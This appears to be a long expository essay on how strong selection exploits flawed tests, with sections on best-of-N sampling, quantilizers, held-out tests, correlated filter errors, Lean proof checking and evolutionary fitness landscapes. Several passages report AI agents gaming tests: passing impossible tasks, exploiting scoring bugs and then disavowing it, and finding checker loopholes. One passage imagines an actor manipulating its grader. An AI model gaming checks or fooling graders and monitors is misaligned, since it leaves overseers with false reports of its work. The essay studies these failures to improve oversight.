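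The same problem occurs in robotics. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into a robot's movements, with scores for safety and task success. As the number of candidate actions grew, the predicted scores of the chosen actions were increasingly too optimistic.

### Selecting less hard

The simplest remedy is to stop sampling earlier. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two overlapping normal curves to the scores seen so far, treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once it estimates that accuracy has begun to fall. With the reward model most prone to this decline, the rule gave better accuracy than the full budget on the data sets where extra samples did harm, and it used far fewer samples. It can fail badly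 where wrong answers score higher on average, because it then treats them as correct.

Stopping early also reduces coverage. If one answer in a thousand is good and the turning point comes at 100 samples, a search that stops there has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing a good one. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early. The models moved less far from the starting point, but their gold score at a given distance was no better. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed that such a penalty cannot be relied on if the errors have heavy tails.

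Another option is to keep sampling but trust the top score less. "Soft" best-of-n draws a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. In the robot experiments, with 75 candidates per choice, no single setting was best for both safety and success, and the benefit was modest. Huang and colleagues devised a more elaborate method that limits how strongly selection can favour answers the model rarely writes. They prove that its performance does not decline as the number of samples grows. The user still has to set the limit, and a cautious setting loses some of the benefit of an accurate reward model. Combining several reward models also helps, although *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that such ensembles do not eliminate the problem.

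For docking, Lyu and colleagues recommend spreading the tests over the ranking. A laboratory would test 20 molecules from ranks 1 to 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on, in five bands down to rank 1,000,000, instead of testing the top 100. In their simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. In the simplified example with 10,000 artefacts, the first three bands contain only artefacts, so 60 of the 100 tests would still be wasted.

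Spreading the picks does little harm in a library of a billion, where the top million may all have similar scores. In a library of a million, the lowest band would cover nine-tenths of the library, so 20 of the tests would be close to random picks. The method also doesn't help with ordinary molecules whose scores are moderately too high, because these occur throughout the ranking.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a rule in 2016 that comes with a guarantee. A *quantilizer* picks at random from the top fraction q of candidates, where some trusted base distribution determines how common each candidate is. Let P(x) be the probability of candidate x under that distribution, and let its harm be any number that is never negative. Within the top fraction, the quantilizer chooses x with probability P(x)/q, so

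expected harm = sum over the top fraction of (P(x)/q) × harm(x)

≤ (1/q) × sum over all candidates of P(x) × harm(x)

The last sum is the expected harm of a random pick from the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent therefore has at most 100 times that expected harm, and each additional bit of selection pressure at most doubles the limit. The limit holds however the errors are distributed, even if nobody knows what the harm would be.

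Taking the best of N independent candidates has a similar limit of N times the baseline, since a harmful candidate can be chosen only if it is in the batch. This limit weakens as N grows. A quantilizer's limit stays the same, because a larger search only locates the top fraction more accurately.

If a laboratory in the docking example picked its 100 molecules at random from the top thousandth of the library, at most 1 per cent of them, on average, would be artefacts, no matter how the artefacts scored. But the screens against AmpC reached their best hit rates only at about the top 1 in 250,000. At that fraction, the guarantee no longer rules out every pick being an artefact, so the chemists have to rely on experience and additional checks.

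The same inequality limits the benefits. If a share p of the candidates is good, the chance that a quantilizer returns a good one is at most p/q. When one design in a million is good and q is one in a thousand, the chance is at most one in a thousand. A quantilizer can be both safe and useful only if good designs are much more common than harmful ones. Then q can be as small as p and still far larger than the harmful share. This condition is hard to meet when good designs are very rare, because harmful ones must be far rarer still in the base distribution.

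### Searching for a grader's mistakes

Some alignment researchers object to any search for the highest grade. They have in mind an AI system in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. In the searches above, selection favoured scoring errors that arose by accident, but an actor that understands its grader can look for errors on purpose.

If a simulated panel of people grades plans by estimating how many diamonds each would produce, some possible plan may manipulate the panel into writing down an enormous number. That plan would outrank every honest plan for making diamonds, and a capable enough actor would find it. Choosing a goal as simple as diamond production doesn't help much, because the grader can still be fooled. A better grader would have fewer flaws, but the actor could still succeed by exploiting a single remaining one.

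A natural reply is that checking a plan is easier than inventing it, which is often true when the inventor is trying to solve the problem but less often when the plan is designed to get past the checker. The objectors would rather build a system whose goal is to produce diamonds than one whose goal is to get a high grade for producing them. A pupil who wants to learn and a pupil who wants only good marks may behave alike for years, but only the second has a reason to look for the teacher's blind spots. The objectors are also sceptical of quantilizers, because someone would have to find a base distribution whose top plans mostly produce diamonds.

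The docking results give the objection some support. Artefacts filled the top 100 because so many molecules were scored, even though nothing was searching for the software's flaws. A generator that looked for flaws would presumably need far fewer attempts. The objection is much weaker when there are few candidates or the grader has no flaws. A person choosing among three projects may overrate one, but seldom disastrously, and a sound proof checker gives an actor nothing to exploit. The proposed alternative also has a problem, because developers would have to tell from a system's behaviour whether it is pursuing diamonds or a high grade, and the two can look the same until the system finds a flaw in the grader.

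## Making the filter stronger

Weaker selection limits the damage from a flawed test, but it also yields fewer good designs. The alternative is to improve the test, most easily by keeping some tests out of the search.

### Held-out tests

Suppose a tester has 1,000 lists for checking sorting programs. The search can use 500 of them any number of times, and the tester keeps the other 500 as *held-out tests*. A program that merely stores the right answers to the search lists will pass all of those and fail nearly all the held-out tests. If the held-out lists resemble those in real use, a program's success rate on them is a fair estimate of its success rate in real use.

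The estimate is fair only if the search does not depend on the held-out results. If the tester searches for another program after each failure, the risk of a false pass builds up, as it does over repeated attempts at a hard task.

Held-out tests wear out faster if the search receives scores as well as passes and failures. For example, someone who knows nothing about a subject might be allowed to submit answer sheets for a held-out test of 100 yes-or-no questions and see their scores. This person fills in 101 sheets by tossing a coin. The scores differ from 50 by about 4 points on average, so reversing every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 raises the average to about 54. Each score reveals a little about the answers, and the person combines this information by answering each question as the majority of the 101 sheets do. The combined sheet gets about 79 questions right. On new questions,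 the majority of 101 coin tosses would still be right only half the time.

If a tester reveals only whether each program passed, the same set of tests can be reused, and the formula for fixed lists gives the number needed. At the same 1 per cent error rate and 99 per cent confidence as before, a series of up to 100 programs that stops at the first pass needs one set of about 920 tests. Using a fresh set of 460 for each program would take up to 46,000.

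The tests also have to stay hidden. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an AI agent solves an evaluation task using information the evaluators didn't mean it to have. It found an example in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs discussed earlier.

### Turning failures into tests

When a tester finds an input on which a program fails, they can add that input to the tests the search uses. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* automates this with a proposer and a checker. The proposer finds a program that passes every stored test, and the checker looks for an input on which that program fails. If the checker finds one, it adds the input to the stored tests and the proposer tries again.

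The 27 small programs for sorting three numbers show how this works. The three compare-and-swap steps are A (places 1 and 2), B (places 2 and 3) and C (places 1 and 3). The proposer picks the alphabetically first program that sorts all the stored lists, and the checker tests it on the six orders of 1, 2 and 3.

| Round | Stored lists | Programs that sort them | Proposal | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
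| 1 | none | 27 | AAA | 1 3 2 |
| 2 | 1 3 2 | 19 | AAB | 2 3 1 |
| 3 | 1 3 2 and 2 3 1 | 12 | ABA | nothing |

AAA never compares the number in third place, so it leaves 1 3 2 unchanged. Only programs with a B step can sort that list, which rules out 8 of the 27. The next proposal, AAB, fails on 2 3 1, which it turns into 2 1 3. Twelve programs sort both stored lists. The first of them, ABA, sorts all six orders, and since its steps only compare and swap, it sorts any three numbers.

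The two stored lists left 12 programs, including all 6 good ones, which raised the share of good programs from 22 to 50 per cent. A random pick from the 12 would still be wrong half the time. The certainty comes from the checker, which covered every case. It had to examine only 3 programs instead of 27, which matters when a full check is slow.

Most checkers can't cover every case. The loop then ends when the checker stops finding failures, and faults of a kind it doesn't test for will remain. Yu and colleagues' audit of AI-written patches had this limitation. The stored failures can't be used as held-out tests, because the proposer has fitted its programs to them.

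### Combining filters

Suppose a test suite and a code review each let through 1 bad program in 1,000. The false-pass rate of the pair is

f(both) = f(tests) × share of the tests' false passes that also get past the review

Suppose the tests and the review each pass 1 in 1,000 bad programs. If their mistakes are independent, together they pass one bad program in a million. If a tenth of the tests' false passes also get past the review, together they pass 1 in 10,000, and the review adds 3.3 bits instead of 10. True-pass rates also multiply, so two filters that each accept 90 per cent of good programs may accept only 81 per cent between them.

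Two filters can share mistakes even if neither influences the other. Suppose 99 per cent of bad programs have obvious faults that both filters always catch. The remaining 1 per cent have subtle faults, and each filter independently misses a tenth of those. Each filter alone then passes 1 in 1,000 bad programs, and the pair together passes 1 in 10,000. Adding a third filter of the same kind would reduce this to 1 in 100,000, whereas it would be 1 in a billion if the filters' mistakes were independent across all bad programs.

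Software engineers once hoped to get very high reliability from *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write N programs from the same specification and a majority vote decides each output. If three versions are each wrong on 1 input in 1,000, independently of one another, at least two are wrong together on about 3 inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 versions of one program through a million automated tests each and rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the assumption that the versions failed independently. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that the versions, written at two universities, were individually very reliable, but that substantially more inputs caused multiple versions to fail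 than would be expected if failures were independent.

If each version shares a tenth of its failures with each of the others, a vote among three versions is wrong on 1 to 3 inputs in 10,000. That is better than one version alone, but 30 to 100 times worse than if the versions failed independently.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failure rates are very low.

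At less extreme rates, a tester can measure the overlap. Showing directly that a pair of filters passes fewer than one bad program in a million would take 3 million bad programs, none of which passes both filters. A tester can do less work by testing bad programs until 300 pass, which takes about 300,000 programs, and sending only those 300 to review. If the review rejects them all, the 3/n formula puts the overlap below 1 per cent, and so the pair's false-pass rate below about 1 in 100,000.

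Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with the idea again. But language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Random mistakes on a question with four options would coincide a third of the time. The models' errors were correlated, and the correlation was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models that had the same developer or base architecture. Some of this may occur because one wrong answer is more tempting than the others, but that doesn't help anyone who uses one model to check another. This overlap also explains why mixing in a second model gained so little in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*

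A more accurate reviewer may help less than its accuracy suggests if it makes the same mistakes as the author. It is safer to combine filters that work in different ways, such as reviewing the program and running it.

### Generators that aim at the test

Suppose a tester runs a filter on a million bad programs from a generator whose output doesn't depend on the tests, and 10 of them pass. The false-pass rate is 1 in 100,000. A generator that is rewarded for each pass may learn to produce programs like those 10 every time. Its false-pass rate would then be close to 1, even though the tests have not changed.

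This can happen without any intent to deceive. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model rewrite programs, scores the results with checking code, and builds on the better ones. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used it on 67 mathematical problems and observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search sometimes found loopholes in the set-up instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from using cheap language models as part of the check, and others from checkers that tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere.

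Suppose such a checker must confirm that a function is never negative between 0 and 1, but it tests the function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at each of those points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. A random function would hardly ever have this shape, but if negative values improve the score, selection will favour it.

AI agents can often read the tests as well. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured in *ImpossibleBench* how often agents pass when no honest solution exists. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. Any program that passes is therefore incorrect. They told agents to follow the description, and to stop and report the problem if a test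 was faulty.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 per cent of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer.

How much harm this does depends on how many tasks an agent can solve honestly. Suppose an agent cheats its way past the tests on half the tasks it can't solve. If it can solve 80 per cent of a batch, 89 per cent of its passes are good. If it can solve only 10 per cent, the figure drops to 18 per cent. (An agent may behave differently on a task that is merely difficult than on an impossible one.)

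Zhong and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Stricter instructions.** On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, the wording of the instructions moved GPT-5's cheating rate between 92 and 1 per cent. On SWE-bench the effect was much smaller.
- **A way out.** When agents could ask for human help and end the task, GPT-5's rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
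- **Hidden tests.** These cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only tests restored honest performance and prevented some of the cheating.
- **AI monitors.** Language models that read the agents' transcripts caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. A monitor that catches 65 per cent and never flags honest work adds 1.5 bits.

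Models have changed a lot since then. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 had 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8 per cent.

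Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, cheating becomes likely over enough opportunities. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. If each one carried an independent chance of cheating at that rate, 100 of them would give a 55 per cent chance of at least one false result.

The rates also vary between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety. That was still the lowest rate of any model on the benchmark, and the next lowest was 39 per cent. A tester therefore needs the rate for the model and tasks they are using.

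The problem can arise even when models understand what people want. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such cheating when asked.

### Proof checkers

A generator can't exploit mistakes that the filter doesn't make, and proof checkers make almost none. In the proof assistant Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step unless the author explicitly marks the gap or adds an assumption, and readers can look for both. The kernel could contain a bug, but a second, independently written checker makes a bug less likely to go unnoticed.

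A search can grow without becoming less reliable if its filter never approves a wrong answer. Suppose a human referee approves one wrong proof in 1,000. If a search produces 10,000 wrong proofs, the referee will approve about ten of them. A sound proof checker approves none, so more attempts only raise the chance of finding a correct proof.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture came from a search of this kind. The conjecture, which dates from 2008, concerns functions of many two-valued inputs, each −1 or 1. If such a function is a polynomial of low degree and its values stay between −1 and 1, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, proved that some input always has

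influence ≥ c × V^(5/2) / d^6

Here V is the function's variance, d is an upper bound on its degree, and c is a positive constant. An input's influence is half the change in the function when that input flips, squared and then averaged over all settings of the inputs. The theorem implies that, on most settings of the inputs, a classical algorithm can approximate a quantum algorithm's chance of answering yes with polynomially more queries to the data.

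Turturean, who works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, built a system in which instances of an unreleased Anthropic model proposed, combined and tested ideas and supervised one another. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean's kernel accepted both the main theorem and the version in Aaronson and Ambainis's original form.

Human checking can miss errors, as an earlier proof shows. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the same conjecture, and Scott Aaronson wrote about it in a blog post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. According to an update to the post, they withdrew the proof because Paata Ivanishvili had found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. In 2026 Aaronson accepted the new proof as correct without fully understanding it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. Mathematicians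 have since written it up for other specialists in *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (2026), and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives a separate argument.

Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean accepted the four final theorems with no gaps or added assumptions. This formal check did not cover the paper's text, and one of the paper's theorems relies on a result by other mathematicians that nobody had formalised. A person also has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the published conjecture. That takes far less reading than checking the proof, because the conjecture is a few lines long and the paper is nearly 60 pages.

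Checking a proof takes more work than running tests, so it makes sense to apply easier filters first. Georgiev and colleagues did this when AlphaEvolve found new Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in three-dimensional spaces with finitely many points. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a formula for the size of the sets. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases, and in one case had a third system, AlphaProof, write a full proof in Lean. In four dimensions they had no exact formula to compare, and the proofs were too hard for the 2025 version of AlphaProof, so they checked them by hand.

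### Whether the statement says what was meant

A proof checker guarantees only that a design meets the formal specification, which can be wrong. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. Requiring the output to contain every number that occurs in the input, and no others, would exclude that program, but one that drops repeated numbers would still pass. To exclude both, the specification must require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

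*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives a mathematical example. The theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum (on the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded). The paper writes it in Lean in three ways, and Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements:

- The faithful version says that if the set is not empty, it has a point x where the function is at least as large as at every other point y.
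- Another version leaves out "not empty". It is false, because an empty set has no points at all.
- The last version swaps the order, so that for every y there is an x where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself.

The false version would waste search time, but no sound checker would accept a proof of it. The trivial version is more dangerous because a search would prove it at once, and a careless reader might mistake the result for the real theorem. If the system that looks for the proof also writes the formal statement, selection will favour whichever version is easiest to prove. Settling the statement before the search begins is therefore safer.

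A correct theorem can also come with a paper whose argument nobody has checked. In 2026, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) accepts that the Lean code establishes the theorem and makes no claim about whether the paper's argument is right, but shows that the argument differs from the Lean proof in several places. One estimate in the paper needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls, while the closest Lean version needs five more and so proves something weaker. Another estimate differs in both its bound and its proof.

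A smaller example from Bastounis and colleagues shows how this can happen. They asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the original expression is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem that used the correct factors, even though the submitted proof was wrong. Anyone who wants to rely on a lemma in a paper needs to know whether the formal proof contains that lemma.

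Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. So no automatic translator can be perfect, but we can infer little from this about how hard it is to check one short statement.

Some groups build that check into their procedures. *AIProver* (2026), a system for translating mathematical research into Lean, tells its language model to go through the English theorem clause by clause and find the part of the formal statement that expresses each one. The model then looks for anything in the formal statement that is missing from the English, such as an extra assumption. According to the instructions, people tend to skip this reverse check, and Lean will not catch such mismatches.

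The failures of a search can also improve a specification. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of formally stated problems whose maintainers regularly run AI systems on them. A run may solve a problem or expose a faulty statement, which the maintainers then revise. This is much like counterexample-guided synthesis, except that it corrects the specification instead of the program. Some faults come from the translation into Lean, and others from omissions or errors in the original. Several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 led to a more precise version of the original question.

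Two people can also formalise the same claim separately. After an AI proved the conjecture in the LessWrong post *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a reader who had already written a formal version by hand reported that the proof also worked for that version, with a little connecting code. Such agreement makes a translation error unlikely, but as with Knight and Leveson's programmers, two people can misread the same sentence in the same way.

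## How natural selection finds rare designs, and how exactly

Testing finished designs is useful only if the generator sometimes produces one that works. In natural selection, the generator is random mutation, which would essentially never assemble a complex organ from scratch. Natural selection can produce complex organs because it keeps small improvements and further mutations build on them, a process called *cumulative selection*.

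### Keeping partial success

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby calculated how much time this can save. Imagine a thousand wheels that spin and stop once a second, each with a probability of 1/2 of stopping in the right position. (Ashby wrote about variables becoming stable, but the arithmetic is the same.) The time needed to get all thousand right depends on what happens to the wheels that are already right:

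- If all the wheels must be right in the same second, and otherwise all of them spin again, the average wait is 2^1000 seconds, or more than 10^293 years.
- If someone fixes the wheels one after another, each takes 2 seconds on average, so the job takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
- If all the wheels spin together and each one locks as soon as it is right, about half of the remaining wheels lock each second. The last one locks after about 11 seconds.

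(Ashby gave 8 minutes and half a second for the last two cases. Both are slips, but the argument doesn't depend on them.)

The finished arrangement is equally rare in all three cases, at 1,000 bits. In the first case a single test has to supply all those bits, while in the last a thousand tests supply one bit each.

The saving depends on three strong assumptions: the right position for one wheel doesn't depend on the others, each wheel has its own test, and a wheel that is right stays right. Ashby conceded that a system made of completely separate parts adapts quickly but cannot represent a complex organism, whose parts work together.

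We can see how much this matters by dividing the wheels into groups. The groups spin independently of one another, and each locks only when all its wheels are right in the same second.

| Wheels per group | Average wait until all 1,000 are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11 seconds |
| 10 | 1.5 hours |
| 20 | 55 days |
| 50 | 130 million years |
| 1,000 | over 10^293 years |

The time natural selection takes to find a design depends on how many parts must come right together before anything rewards the change, and hardly at all on the total number of parts. Selection may easily find a design with a thousand parts if each part helps by itself, but it may be unable to find one with fifty if none of them helps until all are in place.

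### Paths between working designs

In 1969 the biologist Frank Salisbury argued that useful genes are too rare for random mutation to find. The British evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith replied with a word game in *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space* (1970). The player turns one word into another by changing a letter at a time, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Every intermediate must also be a word, just as every intermediate design in evolution has to survive and reproduce. A player who follows such a path never has to search all the meaningless strings of letters.

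Maynard Smith argued that natural selection can work in this way only if working proteins form a connected network in which each step is a single mutation. Four-letter English words form such a network when linked by single-letter changes, while eight-letter words mostly form small, separate groups.

An earlier essay, *Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), gave a rough condition for a network to exist:

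share of sequences that work × number of sequences one mutation away > 1

If working proteins were scattered at random, they would fail this test badly. A chain of 80 amino acids has 1,520 neighbours, with 19 alternatives at each position. If one sequence in 10^11 works, the chance that a given sequence has a working neighbour is about one in 70 million.

But working proteins are not scattered at random. Miller assumes that one change in three leaves the enzyme TEM-1 working, even when it has no spare stability. On that assumption, about 1,700 of the 4,997 sequences one change away would work. Working sequences can therefore be extremely rare overall and still have many working neighbours. Only measurement can show whether they form a network that leads to better sequences.

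### Measured landscapes

Biologists describe the problem using the *fitness landscape*, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. Each location is a possible DNA sequence, and its height is the fitness (roughly, the reproductive success) of an organism that carries it. A peak is a sequence fitter than all its neighbours. Wright worried that populations would get stuck on low peaks in a landscape with many peaks, because selection pushes a population uphill and not down through a valley to a higher peak.

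The first fitness landscapes to be measured were tiny. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2006 study of five mutations that together make a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but resistance increases at every step in only 18 of them, so selection could follow only those 18.

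Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a much larger landscape. In the bacterium *E. coli*, they edited nine DNA letters that encode three amino acids of an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They grew the variants together in a low dose of the drug, sequenced the population before and after, and counted variants that had become more common as fitter. They measured 261,382 of the 262,144 possible variants.

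Only 7 per cent of the variants had a working enzyme. The team analysed a landscape of these variants and their neighbours, 135,178 in all, and found 514 peaks. Of these peaks, 408 were less fit than the normal enzyme, and only 74 counted as high. Yet 76.5 per cent of a million simulated uphill walks from random starting points ended on a high peak, after fewer than six mutations on average. In a more realistic simulation, in which mutants competed, 73.1 per cent of 2,600 populations reached a high peak.

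The high peaks were easy to reach because many uphill paths led to them. A typical high peak was accessible from 69 per cent of the variants, and a typical low one from only 28 variants. Long paths were often blocked. Of the shortest routes to a high peak that took nine steps, only 1 per cent rose at every step. But there were so many routes that an average variant still had about 1,200 uphill routes to high peaks, compared with two to low peaks.

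These percentages leave out the least promising starting points. Nearly half of the variants had neither a working enzyme nor a neighbour with one, and the team removed them. Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, put them back and found 4,055 peaks. In this full landscape, 69.1 per cent of walks reached the top 14 per cent of peaks, the same fraction that Papkou and colleagues had classed as high. But a relative standard like this can hide a large drop in quality. The top 14 per cent now means 567 peaks, and most of them must be less fit than the normal enzyme, because only about a hundred peaks are fitter.

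Li and Zhang then applied that relative standard to five other measured landscapes. The share of walks reaching the top 14 per cent of peaks ranged from 32.4 per cent, for a sea anemone fluorescent protein, to 96.9 per cent, and was generally no higher than in artificial landscapes of the same size and similar ruggedness. They also found a mistake in the original comparison, which had suggested that the trimethoprim landscape had about as many peaks as a completely random one. It has between 9 and 35 per cent as many, depending on which variants one shuffles to make the random landscape.

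Other landscapes are much harder to climb. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied short stretches of DNA where three proteins attach to control nearby genes. They measured 31,975 to 43,222 variants per protein and found more than 2,000 peaks in each landscape, about as many as in a random one. Only 10 to 15 per cent of simulated walks ended on a peak with stronger control than the natural sequence. An earlier study of another such protein, *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, found 2,092 peaks among 17,765 variants, and 58 of those peaks were stronger than the natural sequence. Some of this ruggedness may come from measurement error, which tends to create false peaks. The three newer landscapes also lack data for more than a third of the possible sequences.

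Even when an uphill path to a high peak exists, a population may be unlikely to follow it, because at each step the population may take a turn that leads to a lower peak. Srivastava and colleagues report that on a completely random landscape of long DNA sequences, an average peak is accessible from about 53 per cent of all sequences. But in simulations by Li and Zhang, only about a quarter of walks on random landscapes reached the top 14 per cent of peaks.

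Even a landscape with only one peak can take a very long time to climb. Computer scientists have constructed such landscapes, including one with 120 gene positions on which a population taking one step uphill every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the peak. Nobody knows whether landscapes like this exist in nature.

### Crossing a valley

Populations can sometimes get past a missing step. *E. coli* acquires about 2.2 × 10^-10 mutations per DNA letter per generation, so in a population of 10^8 cells, a particular change to one letter appears about once in 140 generations. Two particular changes appear together in a single new cell only about once in 2 trillion generations. Each further letter that must change at the same time multiplies the wait by about 14 billion, far more than adding a wheel to one of Ashby's groups does.

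The two changes don't have to happen at once, though. Cells with a slightly harmful first mutation may survive in small numbers long enough to produce the second, which then spreads. Srivastava and colleagues call this stochastic tunnelling and note that it becomes important in large populations.

Small populations can leave a low peak in another way, through *genetic drift*, which is chance change in how common a mutation is. Chance has more influence on which individuals leave offspring when the population is small, so a harmful mutation sometimes spreads to every member and moves the population off the peak. When Westmann and colleagues simulated populations of 100 bacteria, the share that reached a high peak rose to between 18 and 21 per cent.

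More DNA positions may also open paths around a fitness valley. Real genomes have vastly more positions than any measured landscape, so small landscapes could make evolution look harder than it is. But measured landscapes cover only variants close to molecules that already work. They give good evidence that selection can improve such molecules, but much weaker evidence about how the first ones arose or how one kind of protein turned into a very different kind.

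### No free lunch

Is it just luck that the landscapes have uphill paths? Some critics of evolutionary theory base an argument on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, provided the methods never test the same candidate twice.

Averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that climbs hills finds high ground no faster than one that descends them. A small case shows why. Three candidates, A, B and C, can each be good or bad, which gives eight possible problems, all counted equally. If a search tests A and finds it good, four problems remain, and B is good in two of them, just as it would be if A had been bad. The result for A therefore gives no clue about B or C, and no order of testing is better than another. The same reasoning holds with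 more candidates and finer scores.

The theorem doesn't require the set of problems to include every conceivable one. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (Sam, Williams and colleagues, 2020) proves a version for any set of targets that is closed under permutation, meaning that however the candidates are relabelled, each target in the set becomes a target that is also in the set. A rule like "good designs are usually close together" can't hold across such a set, because some relabelling would scatter them.

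William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, and the engineer Robert Marks use this result to ask where a successful search gets its advantage. They measure the advantage as *active information*. If a blind search succeeds with probability p and the actual search with probability q, then

active information = log2(q/p)

Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, argue that a search this good must itself be hard to find. A short calculation conveys the idea. Take a collection of searches whose average chance of success is p, no better than blind search, and let r be the share of them that succeed with probability at least q. These searches alone contribute at least rq to the average, so

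rq ≤ p

r ≤ p/q

With 20 bits of active information, p/q is about one in a million. At most one search in a million is that good, so picking one blindly takes at least as much luck as using it saves. Dembski and Marks prove a more elaborate version, in which the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the active information required.

In the strongest version of this argument, mutation and selection can climb a smooth slope, but the slope is as improbable as the organism at the top, so evolution has only moved the improbability from the organism to the slope. Similarly, a thousand wheels are easy to set if each locks separately, but something had to give each wheel its own lock.

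The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in 2007 that the theorems average over landscapes that look nothing like real ones. If every possible landscape is equally likely, neighbouring sequences are no more alike in fitness than distant ones. Changing one letter of an animal's DNA would be as drastic as replacing the whole genome with random letters, and hardly any offspring with a new mutation would live.

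In the trimethoprim data, working variants cluster together. Only 7 per cent of all variants had a working enzyme, but the connections that Papkou and colleagues counted imply that a neighbour of a working variant also worked about 66 per cent of the time, partly because some DNA changes leave the protein unchanged. Westmann and colleagues tested the effect on selection by shuffling the measured strengths among their sequences. Simulated walks reached high peaks nearly three times as often on the real landscapes as on the shuffled ones. The real arrangement was therefore worth about 1.5 bits, even though the real landscapes had almost as many peaks as random ones.

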